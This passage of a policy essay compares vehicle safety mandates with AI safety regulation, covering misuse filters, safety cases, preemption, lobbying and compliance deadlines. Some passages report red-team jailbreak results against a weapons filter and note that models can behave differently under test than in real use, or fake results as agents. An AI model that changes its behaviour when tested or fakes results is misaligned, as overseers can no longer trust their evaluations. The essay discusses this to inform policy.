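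The principle is right, because a cost-benefit analysis that counts only the harms of a new technology will favor doing nothing. But the number 278,000 does little to support the principle, because Frazier and Thierer do not estimate how many driverless cars the bills would have put on the road, or how safe the cars of 2018 would have been. Companies have since gathered good evidence that their cars crash less than human drivers. NHTSA has required them to report crashes since 2021, a process rule of the kind Casper and colleagues want.

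The strength of the argument also depends on how long a particular AI rule would delay a particular benefit. A rule that kept a medical model off the market could lead to deaths, but one requiring a company to report incidents or filter requests about pathogens would delay very little. Neither side has estimated these delays.

### Current evidence on AI safeguards

Companies have published some measurements of misuse filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a test of 10,000 machine-written requests designed to trick the model into harmful answers, 86 percent succeeded without the filter and 4.4 percent succeeded with it. The filtered model also refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and needed about 24 percent more computing power. In a public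 challenge in February 2025, 339 people tried to defeat the filter, and four got through all eight levels.

This test is better than the one NHTSA first wrote for airbags, because it counted the harm the safeguard did as well as the harm it prevented. But the company tested its own product with its own requests, and nobody can say how many attacks the filter has prevented.

Outside groups also rate how AI agents behave. The security startup Gray Swan, for example, keeps a public tracker of its own tests. Such ratings could influence AI companies the way crash-test ratings influence carmakers, by letting buyers compare products. But they measure how a model behaves, not how well a company would catch it misbehaving, and a model that behaves well in the tested scenarios may behave worse in others.

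Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (roughly, from their pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the whole argument and broadly agreed. Its conclusion is an expert judgment, though, and does not measure how well any safeguard works.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation already rely on them. Buhl and colleagues expect the first ones for AI to be "inability arguments", which hold that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. These arguments weaken as models become more capable, and a company must then show that its safeguards work or that the model will not misuse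 its abilities. As of 2024, they wrote, nobody yet knew how to do this reliably. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents in other industries, although most practitioners think they do.

Kroll and colleagues doubt that tests of this sort can establish safety. They argue that benchmarks, filters and attempts to break a model all test components, whereas accidents come from how components, people and organizations interact. They describe how Boeing persuaded regulators to accept a subsystem of the 737 MAX because it had worked in a military tanker. The airliner's version differed in ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and two of the aircraft crashed. Antilock brakes are a milder example, since they worked as the engineers intended but fatal crashes did not fall. These cases are a good reason not to treat a component test as final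 proof of safety, but component tests are still worth doing, since NHTSA's caught many bad designs.

### Rare harms, adaptable attackers and unstable tests

Car crashes are frequent, and NHTSA has kept a national census of fatal ones since 1975. Its 2009 study of antilock brakes in cars had 38,251 cases, enough to show that the effect on fatal crashes lay between a 2 percent increase and a 4 percent reduction. The worst harms people fear from AI are rare or have not happened, so there are almost no cases to count.

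A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If something fails with probability p each time, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to about 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is still plausible. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 percent. Buhl and colleagues give an example of a safety target, a yearly chance below 1 in 10 million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Demonstrating that from experience alone would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event.

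Regulators could instead count smaller failures, such as blocked requests, cheating agents and reported incidents, but the vehicle record is discouraging. The central brake light and antilock brakes both prevented ordinary crashes without measurably reducing fatal ones. Kahane estimates that side marker lamps, which make a car visible from the side at night, reduced nighttime collisions at an angle by about 17 percent, with no detectable reduction in fatal ones. Many of the fatal crashes happened at speeds where a driver would see the dim lamps too late. A safeguard that halves minor AI incidents might likewise do nothing about the worst ones if those have different causes.

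People who misuse AI also adapt to safeguards, unlike a skid on a wet road. Drivers got used to the central brake light, but they weren't trying to defeat it, and its effect leveled off after three years. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will keep looking for a request that gets past the filter, and can share it with others. The average success rate of 10,000 attempts therefore matters less than whether a determined person can find one that works. Unlike measurements of a car's stopping distance, test results for a filter also go out of date, and an estimate from last year may be worthless. This weakens the case for writing any particular filter into law and strengthens the case for requiring companies to keep testing.

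Tests of AI safeguards are harder to repeat than crash tests. The Sixth Circuit struck down the airbag test in 1972 because two laboratories could get different results from the same car. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, and small changes in wording can change the result. Someone also has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Repeating the test many times solves part of this problem, and running a model 1,000 times costs far less than crashing 1,000 cars. A filter that fails 4 percent of the time will show a failure rate between about 3 and 5 percent in most tests of 1,000 runs.

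Repeating a test does not help if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, models can change their behavior between tests and real use. Carmakers have cheated this way on purpose, most notoriously Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that recognized an emissions test. An AI model can behave this way without anyone at the company intending it.

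Publishing the test is also a problem, because an AI developer that knows the exact requests can train its filter to refuse those and little else. A carmaker can design for a published crash speed too, but the car will usually also protect people at nearby speeds. Keeping the whole test secret would be hard to reconcile with the 1966 Act's requirement that standards be stated in objective terms. A regulator could publish the method for writing the requests and keep the requests secret, though a company that failed would have a reasonable claim to see them.

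## Why companies oppose or support mandates

Carmakers sued NHTSA over passive restraints in the early 1970s and over automatic emergency braking in 2025, but they didn't sue over the rules on stability control and backup cameras. The price of the equipment doesn't explain the difference, since NHTSA's estimate for automatic braking works out to about $23 a vehicle, the lowest of the four.

| Rule | Added cost per vehicle | Who benefits | How common it already was | Carmakers' response |
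|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive restraints, early 1970s | Hundreds of dollars for airbags | People in the car | Almost unknown | Lawsuits and an appeal to President Nixon |
| Stability control, 2007 | $111, or $479 with antilock brakes | Mostly people in the car | 29 percent of 2006 models | Support |
| Backup cameras, 2014 | $43 to $142 | People behind the car, and drivers when parking | 57 percent of 2014 models | Objections, but no lawsuit |
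| Automatic braking, 2024 | About $23 | People in both cars, and pedestrians | Nearly all new cars had a version, but none that NHTSA tried passed every run | Lawsuit |

The difficulty of the test is the explanation that best fits these four cases, though so few cases can't prove much. In both lawsuits, the companies could not be sure of passing the test, and a failure can lead to the recall of a whole model. A $23 system that might fail is therefore a bigger financial risk than a $111 system that will almost certainly pass.

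A company's support for a mandate also depends on what its rivals already sell. Companies that already installed stability control lost little when NHTSA required it, while slower competitors had to catch up. Companies that already had automatic braking did not get the same advantage, because existing systems could not reliably pass the required tests.

### Buyers and strangers

Companies also care whether a feature helps sell the product. Mashaw and Harfst note that reformers in 1966 assumed safety did not sell, but that at least some forms of it now do. Car buyers could picture an airbag protecting them, whereas pedestrian braking mostly protects strangers.

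Many AI safeguards have the same problem in a more extreme form. At $10 million a life, a safeguard that prevents ten expected deaths a year in the United States is worth $100 million a year, or about 30 cents for each of the country's roughly 340 million people. If the AI company has a million paying customers, they receive about $300,000 of that benefit, and everyone else receives the other $99.7 million. A selfish customer who understood this would pay no more than about 30 cents a year for the safeguard, and would get the same protection for nothing if somebody else paid. A misuse filter is even harder to sell because it sometimes refuses the customer's own legitimate requests.

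Some safeguards protect the buyer. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts wants to know that the agent won't delete files or fake results, so it has a reason to pay for monitoring. Protecting model weights from theft helps the developer, though the developer has no reason to spend in proportion to the harm a theft could do to the rest of the world. A law adds the most when a safeguard benefits neither the buyer nor the seller much, as with filters that stop a model from helping someone make biological weapons.

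Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks market forces can do more than this implies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in that practice afterwards. This is plausible for researchers, who are scarce and care more about safety than the average customer. But Amodei offers no figures, and he accepts that competition also pushes companies away from such practices.

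### *Geier* and *Williamson*

The threat of lawsuits can push a company to add a safety feature, and a federal mandate can remove that threat. In 1992 Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda Accord in Washington, D.C., and was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belts. She sued Honda, arguing that the car was negligently designed because it had no airbag. Honda answered that it had complied with Secretary Dole's 1984 rule, which for the 1987 model year required passive restraints in only 10 percent of each company's cars and let the company choose the type.

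The 1966 Act overrides state standards that differ from federal ones, but its savings clause preserves liability under common law, the judge-made law behind most injury suits. That clause seemed to support Geier's case.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled 5–4 for Honda. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that the savings clause kept the Act from blocking all such lawsuits automatically, but did not protect a lawsuit that would defeat the purpose of a federal rule. The Department of Transportation had wanted a mix of devices and a gradual phase-in to give companies time to learn what worked, costs time to fall and the public time to get used to the devices. A legal duty to put an airbag in every 1987 Accord would have undone that plan.

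Justice John Paul Stevens replied for the dissenters that the rule only set a minimum, so Honda could have put airbags in every car without breaking it. His point is strong because the rule gave extra credit for doing so. But the department had considered requiring airbags in every car and decided against it, so Breyer had good grounds for calling the gradual approach deliberate.

The Court reached the opposite result in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Thanh Williamson died in 2002 when another vehicle hit her family's 1993 Mazda minivan head-on. She had only a lap belt in her rear aisle seat, while relatives wearing lap and shoulder belts survived. The federal standard let makers install either kind of belt in that seat, and Mazda argued that, after *Geier*, a lawsuit could not take away that choice. The justices unanimously disagreed. The department had allowed lap belts because it thought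 shoulder belts in those seats were not worth their cost, and it was not trying to preserve a mix of belt types. Breyer reasoned that if every such judgment blocked lawsuits, all federal minimum standards would become maximums.

The Court had ruled similarly on boats. The Coast Guard decided in 1990 not to require propeller guards. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the justices let a family sue over a death that a guard might have prevented, because an agency that declines to require something has not forbidden the states to require it.

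A federal rule therefore protects a company from lawsuits best when it offers options and gives a reason for wanting variety. The proposed federal AI laws would mostly leave the choice of safeguards to developers. If Congress wrote that it wanted developers to try different methods, a court could read the law as the Supreme Court read Dole's rule, and someone harmed by a poorly protected model might lose the right to sue over the developer's choice of safeguards. A savings clause would not necessarily prevent this, since the statute in Geier had one.

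### Federal displacement of state AI laws

Federal car standards replace state rules. For AI, the federal government has tried to remove state laws before setting standards of its own. In 2025 a proposal in Congress would have barred states for ten years from regulating AI. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, Amodei opposed it, arguing that the technology would change much faster than that. The Senate removed the ban that July by 99 votes to 1.

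The administration then tried to act without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

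The FTC's argument resembles Honda's, but Honda could point to a detailed rule on the device in dispute, while the FTC mainly enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Congress has not passed safety rules for AI developers that a state law could conflict with, and *Williamson* and *Sprietsma* make it hard to argue that federal silence is enough to preempt state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency lacks the authority to preempt state law. No court has ruled on the FTC's argument. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any judge had decided the suits brought by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, so the suits may have been enough to prompt the change.

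The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size. It would also stop states from adding new substantive obligations for developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave generally applicable law in place.

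In November, Trahan proposed changing this to "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one does. The vehicle statute does not let more protective state standards survive, though it leaves room for lawsuits within the limits set by *Geier*. Floor preemption would give AI companies much less protection from state law than carmakers have, and someone would have to decide which of two differently designed laws protects people more.

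Companies have a fair argument for a single national standard. Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of state laws is costly, confusing and self-defeating, based on experience with other digital technologies. It would indeed be absurd for every state to require a different crash test. But the patchwork for the largest AI developers is still small, since New York copied most of California's core duties, and a company can use the same safety framework in both states.

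The bill's prospects are unclear. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, but the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto anything they pass (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaced the state laws.

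### California's two bills

The two California bills are useful to compare because State Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both and they covered much the same companies. SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue those that failed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. Meta also had reason to worry about what others did with the model weights it released, since a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

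Anthropic first offered support only if the legislature amended the bill. Among other changes, it asked that the state penalize companies only after a harm occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without quite endorsing it. Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own AI company.

SB 53, passed in 2025, dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and most of the exposure to lawsuits. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed, and Meta called it a positive step. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable European or federal arrangements, but it welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. Automakers had accepted the stability control mandate but sued over automatic braking. AI companies likewise objected less to the bill that required what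 the leading companies already did.

### Voluntary promises

Companies often propose voluntary commitments as an alternative to mandates. Seven AI companies made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was about half the possible points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Some of them probably did more than they disclosed, because publishing the details of a security system can weaken it, but even a promise that a company keeps is worth little to outsiders if they can't check it.

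Companies backed away from other promises when keeping them became expensive. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's co-leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, saying that the team had struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Anthropic had promised in 2023 not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped the promise to stop alone, arguing that one developer's pause would not help if others carried on.

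The carmakers' 2016 agreement on automatic braking did much better, partly because it had a deadline and an easy test, and because IIHS published each company's progress.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026, contains less that can be measured. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

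A few months earlier, industry had weakened even a voluntary measure. The administration had drafted an order giving the government 90 days to review the most powerful new models. Trump canceled the signing in May 2026, telling reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). The order he signed in June allowed 30 days. PPC Land quotes a consultant who attributes the change to pressure from the industry, including Sacks. Ninety days is a long time for a company that releases a major model every few months, even if the review costs it almost nothing.

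### Money in elections

Both sides have also spent heavily on politics, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light national rules in place of state laws. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it raised about $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state races.

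On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. AI companies and their investors paid for much of both campaigns, so this was not a contest between industry and the public. OpenAI is in an awkward position because it has asked for regulation while its president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a campaign against a sponsor of AI regulation. Brockman gave as an individual, but a legislator deciding whether to offend the industry may not care about the distinction.

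### The calls for regulation in 2026

Amodei had asked for federal rules before, most recently in June 2026, when he proposed mandatory testing for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed placing evaluators inside companies with the same access as employees, cooperation between governments and industry to control the pace of AI, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk backed the call, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

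In October, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk. He asked for global regulation that would include an emergency brake and incident reports (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). He also wanted governments and industry to act urgently (Digital Journal, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards*).

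Amodei's November essay goes further than the state laws in what it would require. It outlines legislation on five principles:

- assessments of the risks of a model
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the company
- a limit on how fast AI can build better AI, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to develop the next
- control over the pace of the most advanced models, including government power to block dangerous training

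Amodei does not want a general pause, which he considers both impossible and undesirable.

The response to the proposals was mixed. On December 1, Terry wrote in National Review's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) that they had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. A day later, VandeHei and Allen reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also asked for strict limits. OpenAI's leaders wanted companies to prove their safety measures before building more capable systems, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Supporting limits in principle, as the three largest American carmakers did with airbags in 1969, is much easier than agreeing on a bill.

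Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he made a similar charge in September, when he described the alarm about AI as a ploy by the biggest companies and suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the possibility that the companies want to keep out new competitors.

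### Do the leading companies want protection from competitors?

Regulation can protect large companies because much of its cost is fixed. A $10 million annual audit, for example, would take 0.1 percent of a company's revenue if that revenue were $10 billion, but 10 percent if it were $100 million. Anthropic has a lot to protect. Basu reports that in a leaked share prospectus, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned investors that its technology could pose existential risks.

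Most of the rules that AI companies have supported don't protect them from competitors. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. Anthropic has asked for a wait before the strongest model can help build the next one. This would slow the leader and let others catch up, so it would be an odd request if Anthropic wanted only to protect its position. Export controls look more self-interested because they hold back Chinese competitors, though there are also security reasons for them. Government power to block releases could also hurt developers of open-weight models more than others, because they can't add a filter after release and expect everyone to use it.

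Companies can also capture a regulator by supplying most of what it knows. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for this by counting the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, trade groups and civil society organizations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research articles about eight times as often. Only individuals cited fewer sources than businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

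Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies capturing regulators through public comments alone, though they acknowledge that companies also have lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. They add that companies asking for evidence-based policy might be expected to cite more evidence. Both points are reasonable, but counting citations misses the most important information. Before NHTSA tightened the stability control schedule, six carmakers gave it their production plans in confidence. An AI company's most valuable evidence is likewise its internal test results and incident records, which it can withhold or share privately.

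A rule that companies support out of self-interest may still be good. Insurers campaigned for airbags partly because airbags would reduce their claims, and airbags have since saved tens of thousands of people. Lawmakers need to check whether a rule reduces the risk and whether it burdens newcomers more than the risk they pose justifies.

### Relief from a race

The other explanation is that companies want to slow down but would lose profits by doing it alone. Suppose two AI developers would each earn $10 billion if both raced, and $12 billion if both slowed down and avoided some costly accidents. If only one slowed down, it would earn $5 billion and its rival would earn $15 billion. Each earns more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and earn $10 billion. Both would therefore support a law that made them slow down.

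Companies could try to agree among themselves, but agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled by promising not to do so. An AI company that wanted to agree with its rivals to slow down would have good reason to want a law that backs the agreement.

Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation fairly well. It dropped its promise to stop alone and then asked for a law that would slow everybody. But in November 2026 it postponed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for such a law, so a company can evidently slow down a little on its own. Amodei's critics can also reply that a company risks little by asking for a law it doesn't expect to pass.

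The history of the airbag suggests that fear of losing sales to rivals does not fully explain why companies oppose safety mandates. The rules of the 1970s would have applied to every car sold in the United States, including imports, so no company would have lost sales to a rival that left airbags out. Carmakers still fought the rules. Higher prices could reduce sales for the whole industry, while the people who died without airbags were customers rather than carmakers. AI executives say they fear a disaster that could also destroy their own companies. If they mean it, they have a stronger motive to support mandates than carmakers had.

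A US law would give them only part of the relief they want. It would bind American developers and perhaps foreign ones that sell in the United States, but not a Chinese lab that sells only elsewhere. NHTSA never had that problem, because a Japanese car built to weaker standards did not threaten Ford if it stayed in Japan. A more capable foreign model can threaten an American company's business wherever it runs, and in the government's view it can also threaten the country's security. This is partly why Sacks and Trump oppose strict rules, and it is why Amodei's plan includes talks with China.

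## When a requirement takes effect

The three largest American carmakers told NHTSA in 1969 that they supported airbags, but every company wanted more time. These requests were partly tactical, but changing a car also takes a long time. A rule's lead time is the time between its publication and the date companies must first comply. The 1966 Act's default lead time of 180 days to a year is too short for most new equipment, and none of the four rules kept to it.

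### What sets the lead time for cars

The design cycle matters most in setting the date. A carmaker usually redesigns a model every five years or so and makes only small changes in between. Suppose a company sells six models and redesigns one each year. With one year's notice of a rule, five of the models would be between redesigns. If the new equipment needed different wiring or a new dashboard, the company would have to change five finished designs and repeat some of the testing. With six years' notice, it could add the equipment to each model at its next redesign. This is why Honda objected even to a warning symbol for stability control, which would have required a new instrument panel in every model.

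Rules that require only software changes can still have long deadlines, even though software should take less time to change than hardware. NHTSA estimates that most vehicles need only better software to meet the automatic braking rule, yet carmakers asked for up to eight years to comply and got five.

Suppliers can also hold up a schedule. NHTSA cut the first-year target for advanced airbags from 35 to 20 percent after two suppliers dropped plans to sell devices that turn off the passenger airbag when a child is in the seat. The agency did not want companies to install new technology before fully testing it. It kept the targets for the next two years at 65 and 100 percent. It had expected the devices to save 93 lives over the lifetime of one year's vehicles, so it estimated that removing 15 percent of vehicles from the first year would result in 14 more deaths and 23 more serious injuries.

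NHTSA relies on confidential production plans from automakers to judge how fast they can comply, as it did for stability control. Outsiders can't check these plans, and a company that expects a rule has a reason to understate how fast it could comply. An AI regulator would have to ask for release schedules and internal test results, which AI companies guard at least as closely.

### Credits, exemptions and Porsche

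Credits reward a company for complying early. Imagine a maker that builds a million vehicles a year under the 20, 65 and 100 percent schedule. It must build 200,000 complying vehicles in the first year. If it builds 300,000, it earns 100,000 credits and needs only 550,000 complying vehicles in the second year instead of 650,000. The two-year total stays the same, but 100,000 of the safer vehicles reach the road a year sooner. The credits for advanced airbags expired in September 2006, when every vehicle had to comply.

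Small makers get more time because suppliers serve their largest customers first. The airbag rule excused companies that built no more than 5,000 vehicles a year from the phase-in, but not from the 2006 deadline. It also let "limited line" makers, those selling no more than two car lines in the United States, skip the first year if all their vehicles complied from the second.

Porsche sold two lines, the Boxster and the 911, and its plan to add a third, the Cayenne, for the 2004 model year would have made it ineligible for the option. In August 2002 it petitioned NHTSA for relief, saying it had trouble finding suppliers willing to work with such a small customer. It had built about 56,000 cars worldwide in 2001, while BMW, the next largest independent company, sold almost a million. Other small makers either fell under the 5,000 limit or had a parent company whose larger fleet could absorb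 their cars. Porsche later proposed a new category for independent companies that built up to 100,000 vehicles a year. These companies would not have had to comply until September 2006.

NHTSA refused because this would have raised the limit for small makers twentyfold. It also noted that some suppliers had lost interest partly because Porsche would not provide money and design support. But it accepted that percentages treated companies with few models unfairly. To equip 20 percent of its cars, a maker with two lines that sell equally well must redesign one whole line, which is half its cars. In May 2003 the agency extended the option to makers with three lines, excusing them from the first two years but requiring full compliance in the third. It gave them no credits, reasoning that a company able to earn credits could probably meet the ordinary schedule.

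The concession had very little effect on safety. At a rate of 93 lives per roughly 16 million vehicles, 56,000 cars would account for about one life every three years of production, even if Porsche had sold all of them in the United States.

### Time spent arguing and time spent engineering

The table lists separately how long NHTSA took to settle each rule and how long companies then had to comply fully. For airbags, it uses the requirement that every car have a passive restraint, which automatic belts could also satisfy.

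| Feature | First proposal | Time to final rule | Final rule to full compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbags | July 1969 | 15 years | 5 years, 2 months | 20 years, 2 months |
| Stability control | September 2006 | 7 months | 4 years, 5 months | 5 years |
| Backup cameras | December 2010 | 3 years, 4 months | 4 years, 1 month | 7 years, 5 months |
| Automatic braking | June 2023 | 11 months | 5 years, 4 months | 6 years, 3 months |

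Nearly all the variation in timing comes before the final rule. After it, companies got four to five and a half years to comply, whether the feature was rare or already common. If NHTSA adopts the delay it proposed in November 2026, they will get two more years for automatic braking. For the three later features, the count could also start earlier, when Congress ordered the rules. This would add almost three years for cameras.

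The columns don't cleanly separate time spent arguing from time spent on engineering. Carmakers did real development work on airbags during the fifteen years before the 1984 rule, and the government had to fix its test dummy. Most cars were about to have cameras anyway when companies got four years to install them, so that schedule is weak evidence of how much time engineers needed. The best evidence of how long airbag engineering took is General Motors' 1970 promise to make airbags standard on its 1975 models. If that was realistic, engineering accounts for about five of the twenty years.

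The research NHTSA did in 2012 to justify postponing the camera requirement changed none of its decisions, so most of the three years and four months was delay with no technical result. A lawmaker who wants a safeguard in use sooner would therefore gain more by settling the dispute faster than by giving engineers less time. Stability control shows that a quick settlement is possible when the evidence is strong and the industry agrees.

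### Why percentages suit carmakers better than AI developers

A maker with ten car lines that each sell 100,000 vehicles can easily meet the 20, 65 and 100 percent schedule by redesigning two lines for the first year, five more for the second and the last three for the third.

Suppose an AI developer has three models: a flagship that handles 70 percent of use, a cheaper model that handles 25 percent and an old one that handles 5 percent. A law requires a misuse filter on 20 percent of its products in the first year. If the law counts models, the company can put the filter on the old one and protect only 5 percent of use. If it counts use, the company can choose the cheaper model. Either way, the flagship, which is the most capable model and probably the most dangerous, can go without the filter for at least a year. In the second year, the 65 percent target forces a filter onto the flagship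 if the law counts use, but if it counts models, filtering the other two is enough. The flagship can then go without a filter until the third year, when the company may have already replaced all three models.

Partial coverage is also less useful against AI misuse than it is for car safety. NHTSA could assume that leaving out 15 percent of vehicles would lose about 15 percent of the benefit, because crashes happen to cars with and without the equipment. But somebody who wants help with a weapon will look for the model without a filter. Partial coverage could work better for safeguards against accidents. For instance, a law could require a company to monitor a randomly chosen 20 percent of its AI agents' sessions at first and more later.

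Lawmakers could stagger the dates in other ways:

- **By company size.** California and New York do this with their revenue threshold, which looks at the previous calendar year. This spares small companies, but one that passes the line in November acquires the duties in January, with less notice than any carmaker gets. The text of California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that this may need another law.
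- **By type of use.** The EU does this, with different dates for AI in hiring and AI in medical devices. A regulator can then start where the harm is clearest or the tests are ready. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which can screen job applicants and write poems on the same day.
- **By tested capability.** A duty could begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a pathogen. The date would then follow the danger instead of a guess made years earlier.

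The third seems the best fit for the worst risks, but a company that discovers the dangerous ability a week before release has no lead time, which gives companies a reason not to test very hard. One remedy is to add an earlier, cruder trigger for the company to start preparing. The computing threshold in the state laws could serve as this trigger, because it covers even developers who have only begun to train a model that they intend to take past the threshold. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is also tied to each model rather than to a calendar date.

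### The dates in the AI laws

The EU AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties were set to take effect in stages over three years. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, later changed several of those dates.

| Rules | Date as enacted | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans on AI for sexual images of real people without consent and for child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026 |
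| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with fines a year later | Unchanged |
| Marking of generated content | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; December 2, 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The regulation gives two main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission asked the two standards bodies for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality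 management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

A system that meets these standards is legally presumed to comply. A company can comply without them, but it has to guess what the authorities will accept. The reasons for delay were therefore real, and the Sixth Circuit had postponed the airbag requirement for much the same reason in 1972.

The way the EU postponed the rules was worse than the decision to postpone them. The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied. Companies that had prepared on time got nothing for it, since the Act has no equivalent of NHTSA's credits, while companies that had counted on a delay benefited. Businesses will remember this when the new dates approach. The new dates are also fixed, so if the remaining standards are late again, the EU will face the same choice.

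Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes a different objection. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. On this view a later date can't help, because companies will face the same excessive duties in 2027. The question is whether the Act is hard to meet because the standards are missing or because the duties are too heavy. The delay will partly test this, provided the standards arrive.

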